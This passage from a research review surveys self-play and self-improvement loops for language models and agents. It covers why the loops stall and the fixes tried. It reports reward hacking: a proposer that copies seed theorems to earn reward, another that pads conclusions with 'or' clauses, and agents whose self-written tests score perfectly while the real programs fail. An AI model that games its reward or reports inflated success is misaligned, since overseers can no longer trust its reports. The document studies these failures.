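| 2 | 27.15 | 39.20 | 48.44 | 56.2 |
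| 3 | 25.05 | 37.03 | 49.07 | 48.8 |
| 4 | 25.15 | 38.27 | 46.52 | 42.2 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, when the 4B model gained 5.5 of its 6.5 points. The smallest model peaked in that round and the largest in the third. The project page for *R-Zero* shows the 4B model peaking in the second round on a broader average that includes general reasoning.

Label accuracy fell in every round. A separate check with GPT-4o gave higher figures (79%, 69% and 63% for the first three rounds) but showed the same trend.

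Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the decline. The 0.6B model began to decline after a round in which 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving with 48.8% correct. Label accuracy was nearly the same for all three sizes in each round, so it can't explain why the smaller models peaked earlier. Wrong labels could still contribute, because the same number of errors may harm a small model more.

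The researchers also tried using one model for both roles, as Absolute Zero does. That model peaked after a single round, and its labels were already less accurate in the first round (63.4%). Absolute Zero's shared model kept improving for much longer, possibly because its answers came from Python.

The 4B model could still learn more after the loop stopped helping. Training it directly on human-labelled maths problems gave a score of 48.99, about the same as the loop's peak. Training on those problems after two rounds of R-Zero gave 51.34. After three rounds it gave only 49.62, even though the third round had raised the model's score before this training. The third round may therefore have done damage that the benchmarks didn't yet show, although the 8B model had no such drop.

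### How the questions went bad

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), two of whom had worked on R-Zero, ran it for ten rounds on the 4B model and examined the problems its proposer wrote. The maths score peaked at 49.10 in round three, then fell to 34.60 by round ten, below the 46.17 they measured for the untrained model.

GPT-5.6 Sol checked 200 questions from each round. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The invalid ones had missing conditions, ambiguous definitions or contradictory assumptions. Only 27.6% of the questions that passed R-Zero's filter in round five were valid, so the filter was selecting for faulty questions.

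To test whether the invalid questions mattered, the team took 1,273 of these questions, 507 of them invalid, and had GPT-5.6 Sol repair the invalid ones while changing their difficulty as little as possible. Starting from the untrained model, training on the repaired set gave a score of 49.91, and training on the original set gave 46.54. The original set barely improved the model's score overall, even though 60% of its questions were valid. Some of the difference could come from having a much stronger model rewrite questions, but the result is good evidence that invalid questions are one cause of the stall.

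The other problem was curriculum collapse, in which the proposer keeps writing versions of the same few questions. The five most common types made up 17% of the training questions in round one and 69% in round five. R-Zero's penalty missed this because it compares wording. It split the most common type into 22 groups, each too small to be penalized much.

By round ten, the majority answer was correct on only 2.1% of the proposer's valid questions. Majority voting has collapsed similarly on human-written questions. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as it came to answer "1" to nearly every question.

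R-Zero probably collapsed differently. Its filter discards questions on which nearly all the answers agree, so a solver that gave one answer to everything would have no training data. The solver also still scored 34.60 on the benchmarks. It had got worse at maths in general, but the proposer had also moved to questions that the solver almost always got wrong.

### Keeping the questions sound

Li and colleagues then built R-Quest, a version of R-Zero that checks for both problems. They first trained the solver to answer "invalid" when a question is flawed, using examples labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol. The proposer loses reward if more than half of the solver's responses are "invalid". It also gets no reward for a question if a frozen copy of the original model finds the same type of question among eight others from the batch.

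The table compares the two systems, with maths scores for the same 4B model.

| | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, rounds 1–5 | 49.10 | 51.64 |
| Score, round 10 | 34.60 | 51.92 |
| Valid questions, round 10 (%) | 49.0 | 94.5–97.5 |
| Correct majority answers on valid questions, round 10 (%) | 2.1 | 54.7 |
| Share of the five commonest types, round 5 (%) | 69.0 | 24.0 |

(The range for R-Quest's valid questions covers rounds four to ten.)

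The validity check did more to prevent the decline than the repetition check. Scores collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check, but fell more slowly without the repetition check and stayed above the untrained model's. Comparing each question with sixteen others instead of eight made the questions more varied but lowered the scores, perhaps because it also removed harder versions of familiar problems.

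Even at the end, the solver was a fairly crude judge of validity. In a round-ten test on held-out questions, it rejected 86% of the invalid ones but also, going by the reported averages, about 40% of the valid ones. The loop still worked, because a proposer can easily replace a valid question that the solver rejects, whereas an invalid one that gets through can train the solver on a wrong answer.

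Sound questions did not keep the scores rising, however. R-Quest's scores leveled off instead of collapsing as R-Zero's did. R-Quest had already passed R-Zero's best score after one round, and its last five rounds raised its peak by only 0.3 points.

### Checks for tool-using agents

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that call tools. The proposer writes a user's request, a list of available tools and the correct call. To keep the proposer from repeating itself, the system sets the subject area and the number of tools to include.

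A program then checks that the chosen tool is on the list, that the call includes all the required details, and that nearly every value in the call appears in the request. This last check would catch a task like the thermostat return in the *Self-Challenging* paper, where the request didn't identify the customer. But it would also rule out tasks in which the agent has to look something up, which are more interesting.

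The proposer gets the full difficulty reward when the solver's success rate is near 50%, and the reward falls gradually on either side. It gets no difficulty reward if none of the solver's attempts match the expected call, since the task may be impossible. The loop raised the base model's score on tool-use benchmarks by 92.5% in relative terms. As in R-Zero, the expected answers come from a model, so these checks make a task consistent but don't guarantee that the answer is right.

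### Does the loop run out of things to learn?

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that a loop can continue only if each round's data contains more "learnable information" than the previous round's. This explanation is more general than faulty questions, which don't explain why R-Quest levelled off or why Absolute Zero's gains ran out.

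Learnable information is the part of the data that a particular model can turn into reusable patterns. A page of zeros has almost none because its only pattern is trivial, and a page of random digits has none because it has no pattern. A set of algebra problems may have plenty for a model that is just learning algebra, but little for one that has mastered it or can't follow it.

Liu and colleagues define it by asking for the shortest description of the data $X$. The description has two parts, a model $P$ and whatever that model fails to predict:

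$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P}\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the model's description, and $P$ must stay within a fixed size and computing budget. The learnable information is $|P^{*}|$, and the second term is what still looks random. To estimate $|P^{*}|$, they train a model on the data and add up how much better it predicts each token at the end of training than when it first saw that token.

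They propose three remedies:

1. The proposer and the grader should improve along with the solver, so that they don't lose their head start over it.
2. The model should grow, either in size or in how long it can reason, so that it can absorb more complex patterns.
3. The loop should look for outside material, such as documents, that suits the solver's current weaknesses.

### What the experiments show

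The evidence for this account is thin so far. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues had three models write Absolute Zero-style problems and measured how much learnable information the problems contained for solvers from 0.5B to 14B parameters. Stronger proposers wrote problems with more learnable information, and induction problems contained more than the other two kinds. As the solver got larger, the amount rose and then fell, which they attribute to larger models memorising the data. This complicates the second remedy, since a larger model may learn less from the same problems.

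The other experiment ran Absolute Zero on a 3B model for nine rounds. The solver's reward rose for all three kinds of problem, but the amount of learnable information jumped up and down.

| Problem type | Solver reward, round 1 | Solver reward, round 9 | Learnable information (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | −0.30 | −0.15 | 76–474 |
| Abduction | 0.15 | 0.94 | 49–183 |
| Deduction | −0.04 | 0.32 | 45–160 |

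Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the loop was not producing steadily richer problems, but the size of the jumps suggests a measurement problem. Every estimate for induction was either between 76,000 and 77,000 bits or between 459,000 and 474,000. The method takes its estimate from whichever pass through the data gives the shortest total description, so a small change in the data could switch it to a different pass and cause a large jump in the estimate.

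The rewards may be more informative. In Absolute Zero's scoring, a wrong answer earns −0.5, or −1 if it is badly formatted, so an average of 0.94 means the solver was getting about 96% of the abduction problems right. The proposer's problems had become too easy, and the solver had little left to learn from them. This supports the first remedy without relying on the new measure.

Liu and colleagues did not test any of the remedies by adding it to a loop, and they did not report benchmark scores alongside the information estimates. They acknowledge that the measure is new and that learnable information isn't always useful for the task. They argue for a position, and their small experiments illustrate it more than test it.

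### Which explanation fits best?

The results on model size favour Liu and colleagues' second remedy. Larger models gained more from Absolute Zero and peaked later in R-Zero, where label accuracy was about the same for every size.

The evidence on outside information is mixed. R-Zero's 4B model improved further when trained on human-labelled problems after two rounds of the loop, though the more reliable answers to those problems may also have helped. RemoteZero, another self-improvement loop, reached a plateau that lifted when its pool of data grew, as the learnable-information account predicts. But starting Absolute Zero with the LeetCode programs did not change its plateau. Liu and colleagues could reply that a fixed set of programs at the start differs from a continuing supply chosen to suit the solver.

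MM-Zero, a loop for models that work with images as well as text, was still improving in its fifth round. This is evidence that such loops don't always stall within three or four rounds, but it does little to explain why loops stall. Five rounds may also be too few to show a plateau.

R-Few adds a small number of human examples to an R-Zero-style loop. Its results fit both explanations, because the examples bring in outside information and also show the proposer what a sound question looks like.

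## How far can a loop go when a program checks every answer?

When a program checks every answer, a loop can keep improving for hundreds of rounds. It can still level off or collapse, so wrong grades aren't the only obstacle. Absolute Zero levelled off even though Python computed its answers. In newer systems, the proposer sometimes writes problems that are valid and suitably difficult but don't help the solver with other tasks, and sometimes it stops writing valid problems altogether.

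### A loop that proves theorems

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to prove as many of 3,323 target theorems as possible in Lean 4, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its premises, so there are no false positives.

However, Lean can't determine in advance whether a statement is provable. The targets were automatic translations of school, competition and undergraduate problems, and a translation error can make a statement false. The team removed statements whose negation another model could prove, then used GPT-5 mini to identify other unprovable ones. The second check removed 1,677 of 5,000 statements.

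In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) point out that if a solver only attempts all the targets and learns from its correct proofs, its progress soon levels off because correct proofs of hard theorems are so rare. They added a proposer that writes new theorems for practice.

Bailey and colleagues take this idea further in Self-Guided Self-Play. It has three roles, each played by its own copy of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs. A round goes as follows:

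1. The solver makes eight attempts at every target.
2. For each target that the solver has never proved, the proposer (called the conjecturer) writes a simpler theorem that should help with it.
3. The solver makes eight attempts at each new theorem, and Lean checks them.
4. The guide, a model judge, scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity.

The solver then learns from its correct proofs of theorems on which at most half its attempts succeeded. The proposer's reward is

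$$R=R_{\text{solve}}\times R_{\text{guide}}$$

The first factor is the same as Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, but it is also zero for the easiest 30% of theorems in the round.

### What the guide judges

The guide reads the target and the new theorem but never sees a proof. It rates the new theorem's relevance to the target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and gives a redundancy score of 1 if any premise is unnecessary and 0 otherwise. Then

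$$R_{\text{guide}}=\text{relevance}+(2-\text{complexity})+(1-\text{redundancy})$$

unless the complexity is 3 or 4, in which case the score is zero. A conclusion that joins several unrelated claims with "or" falls into that range.

In one example, the target was a theorem about side lengths whose proof has to consider several cases. By round 195, the proposer was writing a version of the theorem that assumed a particular order of the lengths, which covers one of those cases.

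The guide judges task quality, while only Lean checks whether a proof is correct. If the guide makes a mistake, the solver may waste some practice, but it can't learn a false proof. An unreliable judge is therefore much less dangerous judging tasks than grading proofs.

The guide's standards came partly from people. After a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues read the theorems it had produced and added instructions to the guide's prompt to score theorems lower for the flaws they had noticed.

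### A 7B model against a 671B model

The baseline was the best of three reinforcement learning methods that practised only on the targets. It had failed to prove 1,346 of them after 4 million generations (model outputs). The self-play loop eventually proved almost 10% of those.

They also fitted a curve to each method's progress to estimate where it would level off. Self-play passed the baseline's estimated limit in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own estimated limit was 7% higher. After 200 rounds and 6.3 million generations, the 7B model had proved more of the targets than DeepSeek's 671B version of the same prover could in four attempts.

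By the time it was compared with the larger model, the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and had been training on the targets throughout. One success was enough for a target to count as proved. The result shows that a long loop can make up for model size on a fixed set of problems, but not that the small model would do better on new theorems. The baseline is a fairer comparison because it also practised on the targets.

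Self-play would still level off at about 67% of the targets, according to the fitted curve. Some of the remaining targets may be unprovable because of translation errors that the filters missed.

### Correct, difficult and useless

Removing parts of the system shows how much the choice of problems matters when every grade is right.

Without the guide, the proposer produced far more theorems that the solver could learn from, but their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. More than 80% of the theorems had conclusions containing "or", compared with less than 10% of the targets. This is probably because "A or B or C" is true if any one part is true, so adding parts is an easy way to make a theorem look hard while keeping it provable.

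This degeneration lowered the estimated limit only from 67.1% to 65.5%. Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. This one is slightly larger, and the version with the guide was ahead throughout training, so the guide's benefit is probably real but small.

The targets mattered more. When the proposer wrote theorems without seeing a target and earned only the difficulty reward, the loop did no better than the baseline. The proposer wrote plenty of suitably difficult theorems, and Lean graded every proof correctly, but practising on them didn't help the solver prove more targets. (This version also had no guide, but removing the guide alone cost much less.)

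Keeping the proposer fixed avoids the degeneration, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a fixed Gemini model as its proposer. In this experiment, a fixed proposer beat the baseline but did worse than a trained one, even when the trained one had no guide. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that the fixed proposer wrote and then had little left to practise on.

The solver can cause a stall too. When it was trained with CISPO, a reinforcement learning method related to GRPO, its attempts became so alike that it proved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward for either kind of theorem, so it stopped learning, and the loop ended up no better than CISPO without a proposer.

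### Rewarding problems for what they teach

If two problems are equally difficult, one may still teach the solver far more than the other. *CompassPlay* (2026) tries to measure this difference directly. Let $g$ be the gradient of the solver's loss on a proposed problem with a verified solution. A small training step on that problem changes the model's parameters $\theta$ by $-\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The effect on the loss for a set of reference problems is approximately

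$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta-\eta g)\approx\eta\,\langle g,\,g_{\text{ref}}\rangle$$

where $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the gradient on the reference problems. Training on the new problem therefore helps with the reference problems if the two gradients point in similar directions. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them, so it can't earn more just by writing problems with large gradients.

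The first test used Absolute Zero's coding problems and a 7B coding model, with 32 human-written maths problems as the reference. The table shows average percentage scores on three coding and five maths benchmarks.

| Training | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Solver and proposer, Absolute Zero's difficulty reward | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Solver and proposer, *CompassPlay* | 58.4 | 50.4 |

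Training the proposer with the difficulty reward did not improve maths compared with training only the solver, although the solver-only result comes from a single run. The new reward beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in maths. The maths gain is less certain because scores varied by about that much between the three runs. Computing the gradients also takes time, and the lead was smaller when both methods used 69 GPU-hours, at 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in maths.

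The second test used the same 3,323 Lean theorems as Bailey and colleagues. Here the proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, called the seed, and the seed's proof supplied the reference gradient. The proposer soon learned to copy the seed, because a copy is the surest way to match its gradient and Lean's check doesn't reject copies. By round 75, 96% of the proposer's eligible theorems were near-copies of their seeds. In an earlier round that was checked, 77.5% were exact copies with the names changed. Self-Guided Self-Play is less prone to this problem because its proposer sees only unproved targets, and a copy of a theorem that the solver can't prove gets no reward.

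Multiplying the reward by $1-J$, where $J$ measures the overlap in wording between the new theorem and its seed, kept the copying rate below 0.5%. The loop then needed 40% fewer GPU-hours to reach as many targets as the difficulty reward had after 150 rounds. Both curves were nearly flat by then, so the 40% figure overstates the advantage. After 150 rounds, the totals were 2,031 theorems with the modified reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward, from one run each.

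### When the proposer stops writing valid problems

In *ANCORA* (Yang, 2026), the proposer has the harder job of writing formal specifications, such as "the output is sorted and contains the same numbers as the input". The solver writes programs in the language Rust that must satisfy them, and a tool called Verus checks whether they do. One 3B coding model plays both roles.

The model could barely write any Verus code at first, so most attempts taught it nothing. If a share $p$ of its outputs is valid, the chance that a group of $N$ contains no valid output is

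$$(1-p)^N$$

With $p=1/256$ and $N=8$, 97% of groups contain no valid output, so their update is zero. The few remaining groups push the model away from whichever mistakes it happened to make, which Yang thinks can make valid outputs even rarer.

Three stabilisers are meant to prevent this. The model first learns from a few demonstrations by larger models and then from its own verified outputs. The proposer always modifies an existing specification. A new specification joins the pool only if it is novel and the solver has satisfied it at least once. The proposer earns a reward when exactly one of the solver's eight attempts succeeds.

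The warm-up raised the model's score from 0.4% to 26.6% on Dafny2Verus, a set of verification tasks, and the loop then raised it to 81.5%. The test specifications were also the loop's seeds, so the final score reflects practice on the test questions, though without their answers. PSV, an earlier self-play method that used the same base model, scored 65.6%. Yang's model scored 74.3% with PSV's prompt format. In a separate run seeded only from Dafny2Verus, the score on a different set of programming tasks rose from 8.8% to 36.2%.

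Several variants failed although Verus checked every program:

- When only the solver learned, scores levelled off by step 300.
- When only the proposer learned, its problems became trivial or impossible, and by step 400 the model scored lower than before the loop.
- One run used only the original seeds, along with a few other changes. It reached 51.3% at step 400 and then fell to 12%.
- When the system favoured seeds with the best average reward, fewer than 10% of proposals were valid by the end. Most of the rejected ones contained plausible code but no proper specification.

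Favouring the seeds with the best reward so far kept most proposals valid, but the proposals became nearly identical. Yang ran each variant only once, so these results illustrate how such a loop can fail but don't measure how often it does.

Even the successful run levelled off. Its score stayed between 80.5% and 82.0% over the last 500 steps, although the proposer was still adding valid specifications to the pool. The final model also tried 74 other programming tasks 100 times each. It solved 30 of them every time and never solved 40 others, so more practice on those 70 tasks would teach it almost nothing.

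### What the checker doesn't check

A program can check an answer exactly and still miss a fault in the question. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn everyday planning problems into mathematical ones. A proposer writes a story, the matching equations, and code to solve them. Gurobi, a standard optimisation program, computes the correct answer from the equations, and a solver has to find that answer from the story alone.

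In an early problem, a company makes products A and B, with profits of $5 and $4 per unit and limited supplies of labour and raw materials. The story omits whether the company can make part of a unit. The best profit is $177.50 if it can and $176 if it can't. The training grader allows an error of 1%, so it would accept either answer here, but in another problem the same omission could lead it to reject a reasonable answer. Gurobi can't detect this because the story isn't part of its input. The loop does discard problems that the solver gets wrong in all eight attempts, which should remove many of the worst mismatches.

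Jiang and colleagues reward the proposer for equations in which many variables depend on each other, rather than for difficulty directly, and base the target size on problems the solver sometimes gets right. After 15 rounds, an 8B model averaged 81.6% on six benchmarks. The best comparable model, trained on 50,000 annotated examples, scored 83.9%. When the proposer wasn't trained, the average was 75.1%, so learning to write problems helped considerably here.

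A loop needs to check its questions even when the answers are easy to compute. *Survive or Collapse*, a 2026 study of self-play on code, compares loops with and without a filter that runs each proposed program before it enters the training data. Without the filter, the loops collapsed irreversibly under every reward design tested.

A checker also limits which questions a loop can generate. *PhysEvolve* (2026) first tried a simple physics loop in which each task came from one recorded simulation. In 100 rounds, the loop produced no questions about what would happen if someone intervened, because they can't be answered from a single recording. The grader also gave partial credit for near misses. On one type of task, the model received an average reward of 0.373 without getting any answer exactly right.

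### More rounds or just more data?

A model may improve over the rounds of a loop because later rounds produce better problems, or only because it has trained on more correct answers. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) tested these two explanations. Qwen3-4B wrote short Lua programs and predicted the output of each one four times. If any prediction was wrong, the program joined the training pool with its correct output, obtained by running it. Each round trained a fresh copy of the original model on the whole pool, and the trained model then wrote the next batch of programs.

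The interpreter supplies the answer even if every prediction is wrong, so this loop, unlike most here, doesn't need the solver to succeed. The table gives results on a new exam of 2,340 programs. Results for the trained models are averages over four runs.

| Model | Training programs | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 8.3 |
| After round 1 | 300 | 8.7 |
| After round 2 | 900 | 13.8 |
| After round 3 | 2,100 | 16.7 |
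| Trained once on the original model's programs | 900 | 12.4 |
| Trained once on the original model's programs | 2,100 | 14.6 |

Accuracy roughly doubled over three rounds, but most of that gain was possible without the loop. The same number of programs from the original model gave 14.6%, which is 2.1 points lower than the loop's result. The interval for that difference runs from −0.2 to 4.6 points, so the benefit of letting the improved model choose the problems is uncertain.

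The first round made almost no difference on the new exam. It had looked much more effective on an earlier exam because that one contained only programs the original model had got wrong. All these scores are for answers given without written reasoning. When the original model could reason first, it got at least 47.3% right, so the training mostly made it faster at questions it could already answer.

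### Who chooses the problems?

The longest runs all relied on people to choose a direction. Bailey and colleagues' loop worked towards 3,323 existing problems, and self-play no longer helped when those problems were removed from the proposer's prompt. *ANCORA* started from curated specifications. *CompassPlay* used either maths problems with known solutions or the same Lean targets as Bailey and colleagues.

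Jiang and colleagues needed no example problems, and Schröder's proposer worked only from sections of the Lua manual. But Jiang's loop ran for 15 rounds and Schröder's for three, so they are weak evidence of how long a loop can continue without targets.

Theory doesn't yet fill this gap. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) models the proposer as moving between theorems of similar difficulty, and its first result assumes these theorems are suitably connected. Even if they are, a proposer could keep finding new theorems without getting closer to the ones people care about.

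Theorem proving also makes the proposer's job unusually easy. The proposer only has to write a statement, because Lean can grade any proof of it. An agent task also needs a starting situation and a check. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer explores an environment and writes the checks itself, much as in Code-as-Task, so grades can again be wrong.

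## What happens when an agent keeps its own tests and lessons?

An agent that keeps its own tests and lessons often stops improving, and it can lose abilities. It rewrites its code, tests or written lessons instead of its model's parameters, and a bad test or lesson keeps affecting it until it is removed. The remedy with the best results so far is to compare each new version with the previous one on tasks that the agent didn't write.

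### An Atari player that writes its own tests

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that play Atari games. The idea comes from Jiayi Weng's post *Learning Beyond Gradients*, which argues that a coding agent can keep improving a program by reading its failures, editing the code and adding tests. Weng's agent wrote a program that reached the maximum Breakout score of 864, according to a summary in besthub.dev's *Heuristic Learning*.

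Each run in Guo and colleagues' experiment starts with a weak program and a few tests, and lasts ten rounds. In every round, the model reads the program, the tests and the earlier results, then submits new versions of the program and the tests. Code-as-Task, by contrast, fixes its checkers before training. The self-score, from 0 to 1, is usually the share of the model's tests that the program passes. The true score is the program's average over 30 hidden games, which behave slightly differently from the ones the model can try. For example, they sometimes repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

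GPT-5.5 ended with a self-score of 1.00 in all five games. The table shows its true scores.

| Game | Random play | GPT-5.5's program | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 7.4 | 30.5 |
| Pong | −20.7 | −21.0 | 14.6 |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 271.8 | 1,668.7 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 0.0 | 42,054.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 879.0 | 6,951.6 |

Across seven models and five games, every final self-score was at least 0.70, yet 15 of the 35 programs did worse than random play. (Six of those 15 are Pong programs that lost every point, which is barely worse than random.)

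Some models never found a working strategy, and their tests were too easy to reveal this, while others found one and then overwrote it. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached a true score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, climbed back to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while passing nearly all of the model's own tests throughout. Even careful tests might have missed some of these failures, because the hidden games differ from the ones the model can try.

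### Why self-written tests can miss a bad change

The program and its tests may share a misunderstanding, as with the terminal agents that tested their own solutions. Guo and colleagues derive a limit on any check that relies only on what the agent can observe.

Let $P_+$ be the probability distribution of everything the agent observes, such as test results and feedback, when the new version is at least as good as the old one. Let $P_-$ be the same when the new version is worse. Any rule for accepting new versions has a probability $\alpha$ of rejecting a good one and a probability $\beta$ of accepting a worse one. Then

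$$\alpha+\beta\;\ge\;1-\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-)$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P_+$ and $P_-$ assign to the same event. The proof is short. One such event is that the rule accepts the new version, which has probability $1-\alpha$ under $P_+$ and $\beta$ under $P_-$. The difference between these, $1-\alpha-\beta$, can't be larger than the largest difference.

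Suppose the tests give nearly the same results whether the new version is better or worse, so that the distance is only 0.2. The two error rates must then add up to at least 80%, so at least one is 40% or more. Weighing the same evidence more carefully can't bring the total below 80%.

The inequality doesn't show how informative an agent's tests are in practice. If the tests reliably expose bad versions, the distance is close to 1 and an accurate internal check is possible. An outside check helps only if it adds evidence that separates good changes from bad ones.

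### A hidden comparison

Guo and colleagues' remedy is called SEAL (Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop). Before a new version replaces the old one, a fixed program runs both on a set of hidden games, separate from those used for the final score. If the old version averages $b$ and the new one averages $c$, SEAL accepts the new one when

$$c\;\ge\;b-\max(\delta_{\min},\,\rho|b|)$$

The subtracted term is a small allowance, so SEAL rejects only clear declines. After a rejection, both the program and its tests return to their previous versions. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted its proposal, which makes it hard to tailor the program to the hidden games.

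The table shows true Breakout scores. The ± figures are half the difference between the best and worst of three runs.

| Model | No check | Check by own tests | SEAL | SEAL with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
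| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | – | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

SEAL raised the average score of all six models and roughly doubled GPT-5.5's. But three runs are few when results vary this much, with Doubao's best and worst runs under SEAL 52 points apart. Guo and colleagues also tried two rules, one forbidding the agent to weaken its tests and one requiring each program to beat a trivial one. With either rule, four of the six models scored lower on average than with no check.

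Much of the benefit may come from being able to keep the old version. A smaller comparison of four models gave every method the same number of proposals. The average score was 7.7 with no check, 13.9 with the agent's own tests as the check, and 15.4 with SEAL. All three methods reached similar peaks, but without a check the agents lost much of what they had gained. In the main experiment, which didn't equalise the number of proposals, the agent's own tests gave no improvement on average, so it is unclear how much of SEAL's advantage depends on the outside evidence.

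The hidden comparison can also be wrong. In a longer DeepSeek run, SEAL accepted a version whose score on the hidden games rose from 12.7 to 14.2 while its true score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected all 19 later proposals, so the agent kept the worse version.

On other games, SEAL did better than having no check in 9 of 12 comparisons and tied in two. Both ties were on Pong, where the programs lost every point with or without the check. SEAL can protect a good strategy but can't find one, and it needs a program that can score the real task.

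### Storing lessons instead of code

An agent can also write down what it learned from one task and read it before the next. In *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), a model judged after each web task whether the agent had succeeded. If so, a model extracted short routines from the attempt and replaced details such as "dry cat food" with placeholders. Later routines could build on earlier ones. On a map site, for example, a routine for finding a place by name became the first part of one for finding its zip code. With GPT-4, the method scored 35.5% on WebArena, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent that didn't use human-written routines.

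*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stored more general advice, drew it from failures as well as successes, and retrieved only the most relevant items for each task. This raised WebArena scores by 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 points for three models. The judge correctly assessed 72.7% of the attempts in a set of shopping tasks. The agent's success rate hardly changed when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies from 70% to 90%.

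### The same methods with the tasks shuffled

Most of these gains disappeared when Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce retested both methods with a stronger agent based on GPT-5-mini (*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, 2026). They ran each method three times on WebArena, VisualWebArena (web tasks that involve images) and SCUBA (tasks in customer-management software). They also shuffled the task order on the first two. The table shows average success rates in percent.

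| Benchmark and task order | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, usual order | 54.8 | 54.1 | 56.3 |
| WebArena, first shuffle | 54.8 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, second shuffle | 54.8 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, usual order | 54.9 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| VisualWebArena, first shuffle | 54.9 | 52.4 | 56.0 |
| VisualWebArena, second shuffle | 54.9 | 52.9 | 56.4 |
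| SCUBA, usual order | 29.7 | 28.0 | 31.1 |

ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points on WebArena could easily be chance (p = 0.23). With six runs instead of three, the gain was 1.4 points and still not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Averaged over the two shuffled task orders, ReasoningBank scored 4.5 points lower than the agent without memory.

These agents received the official result of each task, not a model judge's opinion, so apart from a few bugs in the official grader, wrong grades can't explain the loss.

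The usual order seems to help because it runs roughly from easy to hard, so the agent's first lessons come mostly from tasks it can do. Real users wouldn't sort their requests this way. The effect isn't universal, since ReasoningBank stayed slightly ahead on VisualWebArena in every order. But on WebArena, two other models using ReasoningBank also fell below their no-memory scores after a shuffle: GPT-OSS-120B by 3.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.0.

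Memory also made the results less predictable. The standard deviation across runs rose in 17 of 24 pairings of a method with a task category. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank. One likely reason is that an early accident can enter the memory and influence every later task. The pattern was weaker for the other two models. ReasoningBank increased the variation in 7 of 12 task categories for one and 5 of 12 for the other.

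### Plausible lessons that don't apply

When Ye and colleagues read the stored lessons, they found many that sounded sensible but were useless or harmful. The agent often wrote lessons about using a website's API, an interface for programs, although it could only use a browser. It also wrote lessons about asking the user for confirmation, although no user was there to reply. The model that wrote the lessons had not been given information about these limits.

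Unclear tasks had a similar effect. One request read "I have jaw bruxism problem, show me something that could alleviate the problem." The agent was supposed to find a mouth guard in an online shop. It gave medical advice instead, failed, and stored a lesson about asking patients for more details before advising them.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a lucky success. When the map site failed to load a route, the agent estimated the driving time from the straight-line distance, which it calculated with the haversine formula. It correctly answered that the trip would take less than an hour, so it earned the reward and stored the trick. The earlier the agent stored this trick, the more often it used it later.

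Ye and colleagues then gave the model that writes the lessons three kinds of extra information: the grading criteria for the finished task, error messages from the website, and clearer instructions about what the agent could do. This raised ReasoningBank's score by 2.9 points in the first shuffled order and 1.1 in the second. They estimate that it recovered 31% of the loss, but both scores were still lower than the score of the agent without memory. They don't know what causes the rest of the loss. Grading criteria would also be hard to provide for many real tasks, because they can reveal the expected answer.

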